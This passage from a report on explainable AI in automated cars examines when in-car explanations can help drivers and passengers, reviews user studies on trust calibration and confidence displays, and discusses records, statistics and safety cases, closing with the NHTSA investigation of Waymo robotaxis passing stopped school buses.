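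Developers also use "interpretable by design" more loosely than Rudin does. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* applies the term to networks with built-in attention and networks that produce live explanations in words. Neither feature lets a person follow the calculation from image to braking. Attention maps can point to the wrong object, as in the earlier example of the van, and live explanations still have to pass the tests above.

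## Which explanations help the person in the car, and when must they come?

Even a faithful explanation can arrive too late to help. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian and stops in about 1.7 seconds. As the braking starts, a recorded voice says, "The car is braking for a pedestrian ahead." At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, this takes 3.2 seconds. The driver can already feel the car braking, and it stops before she hears the reason.

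The voice could start before the braking, but a car at constant speed covers 44 metres in the 3.2 seconds the sentence takes. To finish the sentence and then stop in 12 metres, the car would have to detect the pedestrian at least 56 metres away. At that distance, it could instead start braking immediately at 1.7 m/s², about a fifth as hard, and still stop in time. A car with time to give a full reason before braking therefore rarely needs to make an emergency stop.

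A shorter message helps, but people also need time to understand it and respond. Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, measured this time with a computer game. A word on the screen named a colour, and 17 players steered a figure to collect coins of that colour. They took 2.58 seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 36 metres. The researchers conclude that people need about three seconds to act on even a simple message. This figure is only a rough guide to driving, because players may have had to wait for a coin of the right colour, and the slowest players took longer than the average. But even half that time would be most of the duration of the emergency stop.

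An explanation can therefore inform some decisions and only account for others afterwards.

| Event | Time available | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking or steering | A second or two | Account for it afterwards |
| Request to take over | A few seconds or more | Tell the driver where to look, if it is short |
| Planned lane change | Usually several seconds | Help her decide whether to object |
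| Speed assistance | As long as she would otherwise speed | Help her decide whether to override it |
| Change of route | Often minutes | Help her choose another |
| Switching the system on | As long as she likes | Help her decide when to rely on it |

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which people tended to agree that near-crashes and emergencies need explaining, and agreed less about ordinary driving. Unfortunately, near-crashes and emergencies also leave the least time for an explanation.

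### A driver at the wheel

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on what a car should tell its driver. In the experiment, 64 students aged 18 to 27 each drove in a simulator for about half an hour. The car braked by itself when an obstacle such as a jaywalker appeared, and three of the four groups heard a voice message about a second beforehand. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. Another heard the "why" message "Obstacle ahead", and the third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

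Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to their own steering. Drivers who heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", did better than those who heard only "Car is braking" but no better than those who heard nothing, so the claim in the paper's summary that the reason alone improved driving holds only for the first comparison.

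Drivers who heard the reason for the car's action, whether or not they also heard what the action was, rated the car higher on a scale that combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" (24.3 compared with 21.4). The researchers treat a higher rating as a sign of acceptance and trust, although a driver could find a car dominant without trusting it.

Drivers drove most safely with the combined message but, according to the paper, also felt the most anxiety, annoyance and frustration. The finding about feelings is shaky because the paper says higher scores mean better feelings, yet it gives the combined message a higher score (15.6) than the messages drivers supposedly preferred (11.8). The researchers may have forgotten to reverse the scale. The difference is also statistically less certain than reported.

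They blame the bad feelings on too much information, but length and timing could also explain them. At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and would end before the braking began. The combined message takes 2.8 seconds, so it would still be playing well into the stop. That might annoy a driver even if she understood the message easily.

Similar caution applies to the driving results. The researchers compared six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the number of times drivers left the road differed significantly. Each group had just 16 people. Still, the experiment gives designers little reason to use the few seconds available to announce an action that the driver can feel. She is more likely to learn something new from a word or two about the road.

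A reason may also help a driver after the car has acted. In the Bosch simulator, for example, spoken explanations left drivers less confused than beeps did.

### A driver asked to take over

At SAE Level 3, a driver who has been reading or watching a film needs to know first that she must drive, and then what to look for. "Take over, roadworks ahead" conveys both in under two seconds. If the car gives her ten seconds' notice, an eight-word reason placed before the instruction would take up almost a third of that time.

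The reason for a takeover request matters because it can change what the driver does. For roadworks, she needs to slow down and find the open lane. If the cause is a dirty sensor, the road may be clear and she can keep driving. If she hears only an alarm, she has to work out the cause while finding the wheel and pedals.

Wang's simulator study with 39 participants, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers preferred more information but might respond more slowly to hazards when they received it. A carmaker that chose its messages based on customer satisfaction could therefore make takeovers more dangerous.

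The full reason for a takeover request can wait until the driver has control. Bairy and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which an explanation given 14 seconds after the request helped drivers understand the situation. It came too late to affect how quickly they took the wheel, but it might help them judge when to rely on the system again.

### Before or after the action

When an automated car has time to explain an action beforehand, research favours doing so. A 2019 simulator experiment by Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared explanations given before and after the car acted. The earlier explanations led to more trust, according to *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025). Lionel Robert, one of the Michigan researchers, made a stronger claim in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous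 Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, saying that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much."

His example is a car that detects an accident blocking the road ahead. It can change route and explain later, or announce the new route first. An advance announcement gives the passenger time to think about it, and she can check it against what the car then does. An explanation afterwards gives her nothing to predict and may sound like an excuse.

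But an explanation given beforehand also warns the passenger. If she knows that the car is about to turn off the motorway, the turn will startle her less whether or not she knows why. To separate the effect of the reason from that of the warning, researchers would have to compare an early explanation with an equally early announcement of the action alone.

The finding also concerns trust, and a late explanation can do more than help a driver report a fault. After a collision, for example, a robotaxi passenger needs to know whether to stay in the car.

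### Reassuring a passenger

A robotaxi passenger has no controls to take over, so Tekkesinoglu and colleagues consider transparency less critical to safety in a fully automated car than in one that hands control back to a driver. They see its purpose in a fully automated car as trust and comfort. That seems right for most of a journey, but if the car stops in a live traffic lane, a passenger who doesn't know why may get out, and a message to stay inside could prevent an injury.

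Both the tone and the content of a message can comfort passengers. Jin and colleagues showed 270 people online videos, each 15 to 25 seconds long, of an automated car following a vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. Each person saw one situation three times, each time with a different message in voice and text. One version gave only the car's status or decision, a "rational" version added the reason in neutral language, and an "affective" version added soothing words to the same information.

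On a five-point scale, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points and the reason with soothing words lowered it by 0.34, a difference that could easily be chance. Both raised trust. The soothing words improved how people felt by 0.18 points over the neutral reason, but neither version made people more willing to use the car.

This fits a distinction between cognitive trust, which is based on a judgement of the car's abilities, and affective trust, which is based on feelings about it. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *From the Head or the Heart?*, argue that research on explanations has neglected this distinction, and *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also addresses it. Soothing words contain no information about how well the car drives or when it might fail, so any trust they add is affective.

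The videos may not have felt dangerous enough to test this properly. Participants rated hard braking no riskier than following another vehicle. They were 0.31 points more satisfied with explanations of hard braking, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a greater demand for information when the risk is high. But Jin and colleagues analysed each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which makes this difference between groups look more certain than it is.

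### When a passenger would rather not hear

A voice that explains everything can become a nuisance. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested whether a car's voice assistant should sometimes wait or stay silent. The researchers gave 41 people, aged 19 to 30, a simulated robotaxi ride in virtual reality. In one half of the session, the assistant spoke at every event. In the other half, it followed prewritten rules for when to speak at once, speak about 20 seconds later or say nothing.

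The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The first number in each pair is for the assistant that always spoke, and the second is for the selective one.

| Event | What the passenger was doing | Selective assistant | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
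| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task on a phone | Spoke later | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke later | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task on a phone | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |

Passengers found the delayed messages less disruptive and more appropriate than immediate ones, and about as useful. Giving no message worked less well. It reduced interruption, but passengers missed having the information, even about a pedestrian they could see for themselves.

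Some of them wanted to know that the car had detected her too. One said that a message "confirms that the car noticed the event", and another said that a short acknowledgement would be enough. "Pedestrian ahead" would meet this need without fully explaining the car's reasons. It is also easier to get right, because it only has to describe what is on the road, although a passenger may still assume that the car slowed because of the pedestrian.

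Average trust was almost identical for the two assistants, at 4.95 and 4.96, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of nearly half a point in either direction. People who already trusted automated vehicles tended to prefer the selective assistant, while people who didn't trust them tended to prefer hearing about everything (the correlation between initial trust and preference was 0.79 for how appropriate the messages seemed). A robotaxi company could let passengers choose how much they hear, as one participant suggested.

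In the emergency vehicle case, both assistants gave the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one about half a point more disruptive. Perhaps a voice is more noticeable after a period of quiet. Differences of that size elsewhere in the study may therefore have little to do with the message.

For each event, the study also compared an immediate message with only one alternative. No participant heard a delayed message about the pedestrian, for example, so the study cannot show whether delay would have been better than silence in that case.

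### Letting passengers ask

A car could also answer the passenger's questions and so let her choose what it explains. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied what people would ask. Seventeen participants watched videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes that they believed an automated car had filmed. They then typed questions to the "car", not knowing that a researcher was answering.

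Participants asked more than 300 questions, and many had little to do with why the car had acted. About 24 per cent were about repairing the situation, such as whether anyone was hurt or whether the car had recorded the other vehicle's number plate. Another 23 per cent were about what such cars can do and how they work. About 19 per cent challenged a decision, for example by asking why the car had moved forward with another car in front of it.

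Those challenges imply a comparison with something else the car could have done. Omeiza and colleagues found that explanations of this kind, which answer "why not?", were the most helpful for understanding, according to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues. But passengers may not ask for them in those words, because few of the questions put to Molaei and colleagues began with "why not".

In a second study, 83 people watched six videos of near-crashes and crashes and took a quiz after each one. Some saw only the videos. Others also read an account of the event, asked a language model questions, or did both.

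| After the video | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57 |
| Questions only | 58 |
| Written account only | 65 |
| Written account and questions | 65 |

The written account helped, and letting people ask questions as well did not help significantly more. People who could only ask questions did little better than those who got no explanation. Passengers can't ask about things they didn't notice, for example what a cyclist they never saw was doing. Only 42 per cent of the questions from the group that could only ask were about the event in the video, so they probably never asked about much of what the quiz covered.

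The researchers based both the quiz and the written account on the same expert notes, so some of the improvement may show only that people remembered what they had just read. They also read the account after the event, with no time limit, which a passenger in a moving car might not be able to do.

Asking questions may be more useful for learning about automated cars in general. People who had both the account and the chance to ask questions scored slightly higher on a test of this general knowledge (a median of 68 compared with 64), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The model answered about 95 per cent of questions about the event correctly, since it had the experts' notes, but only about half to three-fifths of other questions. It dates from the GPT-3 generation. Newer models would probably do better on general questions, but they would still need an accurate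 record of the event to explain it.

The videos actually came from cars with human drivers, so some of the explanations were odd. In one example, the model's explanation for the car coming too close to the vehicle in front was that the car's attention was on "communication", probably because the driver had been talking or using a phone. The experiment can show whether people understood an explanation of a near-crash, but none of the explanations came from an automated car's decisions.

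### Speech, displays and real roads

A passenger can hear a spoken explanation while looking at her phone, and Hamid and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adding speech can increase trust in automated driving. But speech can interrupt a conversation, and it is gone once spoken. Text stays on the screen, and most people can read it faster than a voice can say it. At 240 words a minute, a driver could read the eight-word sentence in two seconds. If she were supervising the car at 50 km/h, the car would travel 28 metres while she read. A short spoken message or a symbol close to her view of the road is safer for her, while a passenger who isn't responsible for the driving can safely read text.

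Explanations can be pictures instead of sentences. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to the passengers' view. Some graphics showed what the car had perceived, some showed its "attention", meant to indicate why it drove as it did, and some showed both. The graphics either stayed on or appeared only in risky situations.

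Showing passengers what the car had perceived improved their ratings of trust, safety, usability and awareness of the situation, even without explaining why the car acted as it did. It did not add to their mental effort. The virtual-reality passengers also wanted to know that the car had detected the pedestrian, but this result is better evidence because these passengers were in moving vehicles.

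Nearly all the other experiments used videos, simulators or virtual reality. These let researchers repeat a near-crash safely, but trust in the sense used here requires some danger, and nobody in these experiments can be hurt. People watching a video also can't feel the car brake, and in the study of passengers' questions, some had to ask whether another vehicle had hit theirs. So the results are more useful for comparing messages than for predicting how much any message would affect a frightened person on a real road. Even the on-road study relied on passengers' own ratings, and it did not test whether the graphics helped them make a better decision.

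Kim, Yeo and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to show the graphics, especially for passengers who felt overwhelmed by information. Some of the same researchers later built *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues), a dataset for studying when passengers want an explanation.

A display that is already on avoids much of the problem of explaining the car's actions in time. If the screen has outlined a pedestrian near the kerb for three seconds, a passenger who is watching it can guess why the car brakes when the pedestrian steps out, without a sentence of explanation or an extra warning. But if a van has hidden the pedestrian, the outline will appear only as the braking starts, and the passenger will have to look at it afterwards.

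## Do explanations correct trust or only raise it?

An explanation calibrates trust only if it makes people rely on the car more in situations that the car will handle correctly and less in situations that it won't. Many experiments instead count an explanation as a success if people trust the car more after receiving it. An explanation that only persuades people to rely on the car more in both kinds of situation would also meet that standard.

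Suppose drivers face 100 difficult encounters, and the car would handle 70 of them. The table shows, with invented figures, how many encounters drivers leave to the car.

| | Car would cope (70) | Car would fail (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 42 | 9 |
| With an explanation | 49 | 21 |

The explanation raises reliance from 51 encounters in 100 to 70, which happens to equal the car's success rate. But drivers now rely on the car in 70 per cent of encounters whether or not it can handle them. Before, they relied on it in 60 per cent of the encounters it could handle and 30 per cent of those it couldn't. Failures that no driver prevents have risen from 9 to 21, and right decisions, counting both justified reliance and justified takeovers, have fallen from 63 to 58. An explanation that passed the test might raise justified reliance from 42 encounters to 49 and lower unprevented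 failures from 9 to 4.

This test requires situations in which the car fails and a record of what people do in them. Without these, a study can only show that trust went up. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, for example, Shen and colleagues (2020) asked people where they would sit in an automated car with and without explanations. Of those who would change seats once the car gave explanations, 83 per cent said it was because they felt relieved and relaxed. The researchers took this as a sign of higher trust, but people might have felt just as relieved in a car that drove badly and gave good explanations.

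Explanations don't reliably raise trust either. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), the Michigan study that compared early and late explanations, described earlier findings on automated vehicles as mixed. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies of AI explanations, mostly outside driving. About half of those that measured trust found that explanations raised it. Explanations tended to make people feel that they understood the system better, but results were mixed when researchers tested their understanding. The review counts findings and does not pool effect sizes as a meta-analysis would, so some of the null results may come from studies too small to detect a modest effect.

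### Good driving with a bad explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when a car drives well but explains itself badly. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds, which included a pedestrian jumping into the road, a flat tyre and a merge onto a busy motorway. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only the explanation, given in speech and on the dashboard, was different:

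- An accurate version might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- A version with the wrong reason blamed a cyclist for the braking.
- A version with the wrong action and reason announced that the car was merging right because of a cyclist, while it was really braking for a pedestrian.

After each video, participants rated the car and chose whether they would rather rely on it or take control in that situation. The researchers dropped three of the 27 scenes because the car had driven imperfectly in them. The ratings below run from 0 to 10.

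| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People disliked the faulty explanations, as expected. More surprisingly, their confidence in the car's driving fell by almost half (last row), although the driving had not changed. It fell by a further 0.45 points when carrying out the wrongly announced action would have caused a crash.

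The car drove correctly in every video, so the faulty explanations wrongly reduced people's reliance on it. Because the study included no bad driving, it can't show whether accurate explanations would have helped people recognise it. Participants also saw the same scene with conflicting explanations, which probably made the errors stand out. Most were young (average age 24), and all were watching videos, so they were in no danger.

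General trust in automated vehicles did not change significantly from before the session to after it. The only change was that participants felt they understood the reasons for such vehicles' decisions less well. The errors seem to have affected people's judgment of the car in the study more than their opinion of the technology.

### Is it a mistake to doubt the driving?

Whether a wrong explanation is evidence of bad driving depends on where the error comes from. Suppose that nine in ten cars recognise road users well and one in ten does so badly. A good car's explanation names the wrong object 5 per cent of the time, and a bad car's does so 50 per cent of the time. After one wrong explanation, the probability that the car is a good one falls from 90 per cent to

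(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47 per cent.

The passenger has also seen the car brake correctly, but this should reassure her very little. If good cars handle such a scene 99.9 per cent of the time and bad ones 90 per cent, the probability that her car is good rises only to 50 per cent. Her doubt would be reasonable, since repeated misclassification was one of the failures in the Tempe crash.

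Now suppose a separate text generator makes the mistakes, equally often in good cars and bad ones. A wrong explanation is then no evidence about the driving, so the probability should stay at 90 per cent. The passenger can't tell which kind of system she is riding in, so she has some reason for doubt either way.

Kaufman and colleagues allow that linking explanations to driving may be "intuitive and correct". This link is easier to defend when a car gives the wrong reason than when it announces the wrong action. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misperceived her. If a car announces a merge while braking in its lane, the announcement did not control the driving, which suggests a fault in the car's speech. Yet announcing the wrong action lowered confidence more than giving the wrong reason did. People may have feared that the car would do what it had announced next time, or simply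 counted two errors instead of one.

The researchers suggest separate indicators for the explaining system and the driving system, so that a passenger can lose confidence in one without losing it in the other, but they warn that this would mislead people if the two systems were connected. Kaufman's participants marked down good driving because of bad explanations. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the opposite problem, that a good conversation after a driving failure could lead people to accept a car again before its driving has improved.

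### Hiding errors behind vague words

A carmaker could avoid visible errors by making its explanations vaguer. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this with 39 people, who each took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes. In one ride, the car called pedestrians "road users", everything else that moved a "vehicle" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", so its words stayed correct even if it had misidentified something. In the other two rides, its explanations were specific. One of these rides had a single error in 22 explanations, which was calling a car a van. The other had errors in 12 of 24, such as describing a green light as switched off. The errors never affected the driving, which was lawful and free of collisions in every ride.

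The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, and how often passengers pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe.

| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers felt about as safe with specific explanations that were nearly always right as with vague ones, although the researchers had expected the vague ones to make them feel safest. They were more anxious on the ride where explanations were often wrong than on either of the others. On that ride, they also wanted to take over significantly more than on the ride with vague explanations, but not significantly more than on the ride with accurate ones. None of them could take over, so the study couldn't show whether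 they would have done so.

Two passengers' comments show how this affects calibration. One preferred general terms because "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The car may have understood no more than before, so the vague wording had raised this passenger's trust by removing evidence. Another, after the ride with many errors, wanted more control specifically at traffic lights, because a person could judge better than the car whether a light was working. This passenger had used the errors to work out where the car was weak.

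The researchers did not fix the number of errors behind the vague explanations, so the study does not show how vague and specific explanations compare at the same error rate. Because the errors had no consequences, the anxious passengers were no better at predicting how these rides would go. On a real road, a car that misread half the things it mentioned would probably drive worse eventually, and then their anxiety would be useful.

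People's predictions of how they would feel are weaker evidence. In the study by Atakishiyev and colleagues, 20 participants judged LLaVA's answers about five road scenes, but none rode in a car or had to decide whether to rely on one. Afterwards, 17 said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt, and 14 gave an answer that the researchers counted as a loss of comfort. Only the first figure was significantly above 60 per cent, the threshold the researchers tested, but a difference of three people is too small to suggest that errors affect safety and comfort differently.

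### Drivers who could refuse a request

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) recorded what drivers did. Thirty people used a simulated self-driving car in which a small humanoid robot on the dashboard asked them to take over for events such as fog and roadworks. The robot gave half the drivers only true information, and a third of the information it gave the other half was false. On the first drive, the robot gave the instruction and the reasons together. On the second, it gave the reasons only if the driver asked for more information, which nine of the 30 never did.

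When the robot gave its reasons at once, drivers complied about equally often whether its information was reliable or not. But when drivers had to ask for reasons, those with the unreliable robot complied less often than those with the reliable one. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanations kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability.

The evidence for this is thin. Drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The published statistics fit a pattern in which five drivers refused once when they got full explanations, three in one group and two in the other. On the second drive, four of the 15 drivers with the unreliable robot refused once, and none of those with the reliable robot did. In an exact test of four refusals against none, the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. The drive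 with full explanations also always came first, so practice may have affected the results.

It is also unclear which part of the system a driver distrusts when she refuses to take over. The researchers treat compliance as trust in the system, but refusing leaves the driving to the car, so she may distrust the robot and trust the automation. A driver who distrusts both would probably take the wheel, and they would count her as trusting.

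The result for takeover times is clearer. Drivers took 2.45 seconds to respond to the unreliable robot and 1.54 seconds to respond to the reliable one, measured from the end of the request. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers were checking the road before they believed the robot. Checking is sensible when a third of the information is false, but it takes time that a driver may need. Neither reliability nor the type of explanation had a significant effect on scores on the Jian scale, the trust questionnaire described earlier.

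### Showing how sure the car is

A car can also show how confident it is without giving a reason. A classifier, such as the network that identifies objects in a camera image, scores each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities, using the same formula that produces attention weights. Scores of 3 for a pedestrian, 1 for a cyclist and 0 for a bin become 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The highest probability, here 84 per cent, is the confidence value.

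Nothing guarantees that a network with a confidence of 84 per cent is right 84 per cent of the time. To check, engineers run it on labelled images that it has not seen before, group its answers by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Here is an invented result for 1,000 objects:

| Stated confidence | Objects | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 555 | 92.5% |
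| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of objects in each group:

0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 percentage points.

This network is overconfident in every group. Engineers can often correct that by rescaling its scores, but the correction may not hold in fog if they fitted it on data from clear days. A low calibration error is also not enough to make a display useful. A network that reported 81 per cent confidence for every object, and was right about 81 per cent of them, would have a calibration error of zero but would not help the driver decide when to watch more closely.

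Confidence about what an object is also differs from confidence that the car will respond properly. A car may have low confidence about whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist and still brake properly for either. More seriously, it can't report low confidence about an object it hasn't detected, like the rubbish bag on the Swedish test track.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, studied uncertainty displays out of concern that drivers who think automation is infallible may misuse it. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. Drivers with the bars took over faster than drivers without them and spent more time on other tasks, which is the pattern one would hope for from calibrated trust.

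*Automation Transparency*, a simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, used an animated heartbeat to show drivers several levels of uncertainty. Drivers adjusted where they looked according to the level shown, understood the situation better before it became critical and took over more safely. But the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. According to Omeiza and colleagues, Kunze's group later moved the information to the edge of drivers' vision so that they did not have to keep checking the instrument panel, which reduced workload and improved takeovers.

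These are the most encouraging results in driving, because drivers changed their behaviour as the display changed. But they depend on the display being right. In a simulator, researchers can lower the displayed confidence just before a planned failure, whereas a real car has to estimate when it will fail. Even an accurate estimate may look like a false alarm. If a car warns its driver whenever its chance of handling a situation falls to 90 per cent, no failure will follow nine out of ten warnings, and the driver may learn to ignore them.

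Some displays show uncertainty about what other road users will do. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) compared such displays in two online video studies with 280 and 238 people. Colour conveyed uncertainty best. Showing the car's own planned path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of others made people feel safer. Seeing the planned path could help a passenger notice a bad plan, but a neat line on the road might also make that plan look deliberate.

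### Confidence and reasons compared

The clearest comparison of confidence scores with explanations comes from outside driving. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, the workers received information from an AI model and chose whether to keep their own answer or use the model's. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. The researchers had checked that the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and they included equal numbers of cases from each confidence level.

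Without a confidence score, people used the model's answer about equally often whether it was likely to be right or close to a coin toss. When they saw the score, they used the answer much more often if confidence was above 80 per cent, and if anything slightly less often if it was below 60 per cent. This is the pattern the calibration test requires, and it held even when people had to decide whether to delegate the case without first seeing the model's answer.

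In a further experiment, nine people saw Shapley values instead, drawn as bars showing how much age, occupation and other facts had contributed to the model's answer. The bars had no detectable effect. People relied on the model equally at all levels of model confidence, although developers of such methods had hoped that weak or conflicting bars would warn them of doubtful cases. With only nine people, the experiment is weaker evidence that the bars did nothing than that they worked less well than scores.

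But calibrated trust did not produce better decisions. The participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own and the model 75 per cent, and the model was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. With only two possible answers, they would have done best by always using the model's. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so their own answers were no better when its confidence was low.

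Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87 per cent of the time and people 51 per cent. Explanations led people to accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, but decisions still improved. Persuading people to accept a machine's answers can therefore help when the machine is far more accurate than they are. It is a poor basis for driver assistance, because the driver is there to catch the car's mistakes.

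Some explanations do seem to calibrate trust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions together with an AI. It found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12 per cent. It also cites earlier work in which explanations improved reliance by showing where the AI might fail. Both kinds of explanation give people something to check the AI's answer against.

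### With only seconds to act

In the income task, people had to wait ten seconds before submitting an answer. A driver may have to decide in two seconds, which is too little time to study a bar chart or compare a stated reason with the evidence. The effect of the confidence score that Zhang and colleagues found probably carries over to driving, because a driver can take in a colour or a short row of bars at a glance. Their finding on delegating without seeing the model's answer is also relevant, since a driver who leaves the next stretch of road to the car hasn't seen what it will do there.

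The display still has to change early enough for the driver to act on it, which is realistic for thickening fog or worn lane markings but not for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

A low confidence score also helps only if the driver can do better than the car. Fog obscures the road for both the driver and the camera, so handing over to her may gain little, much as people gained little from distrusting the income model on cases that confused them too. If the camera is dirty, however, the driver can still see the road. To distinguish the two, a display would have to give a reason, in a word or two, along with the level of confidence.

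Explanations of a car's weaknesses can help before the drive or after an event, when the driver has time to compare them with what she has seen. They would calibrate her trust only if she then relied on the car less in the situations they described and no less in others. Such explanations may not be enough, since some drivers on the Swedish test track hit an obstacle the car had not detected, despite training about such obstacles.

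## What can regulators, investigators and the public rely on besides explanations?

A robotaxi has no driver who could be trained to watch for its mistakes, so regulators and anyone who shares the road with it have to judge the car itself. Besides explanations, they can use records, performance statistics and safety cases.

A record is what the car or a separate camera stored about an event, such as images, the objects the software detected, the planned path and the speed. Performance statistics show how often something happens over many journeys. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.

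Suppose a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus. The table shows what each kind of evidence could contribute.

| Evidence | What people can learn from it | Why an explanation can't replace it | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | What the car detected and did, second by second | A stated reason may be false or leave something out | Why the software chose that path |
| Statistics | How often such cars pass stopped buses | A reason covers only one event | What the failures have in common, so that engineers can fix them |
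| Safety case | Why the developer expects the car to cope with buses it hasn't met yet | A reason comes after the car is already on the road | Whether the car stops for the reason the argument assumes |

The main claim of a safety case for school buses might be that the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the cameras recognise the signals in low sun, that no other rule makes the car move off early, and that remote staff answer questions about buses correctly. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or an audit of staff training. A reviewer can then look for missing or poorly supported claims. Waymo says on its safety page that it uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road.

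The weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and wants it to succeed. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards.

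### The school-bus investigation

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side, is extended. In autumn 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta pulled out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

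NHTSA had learned of the incident from the media, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, but the car had not hit anyone. Much of the later evidence came from the Austin school district, whose buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, and Waymo did not control those recordings.

Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

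A faithful explanation would have helped here. If the car had reported "Moving to let the bus through", an engineer would have known where to look for the fault, whereas a count of illegal passes would only have shown that a fault existed.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Four days later Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it would file a recall. The district said Waymo refused to suspend service and received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

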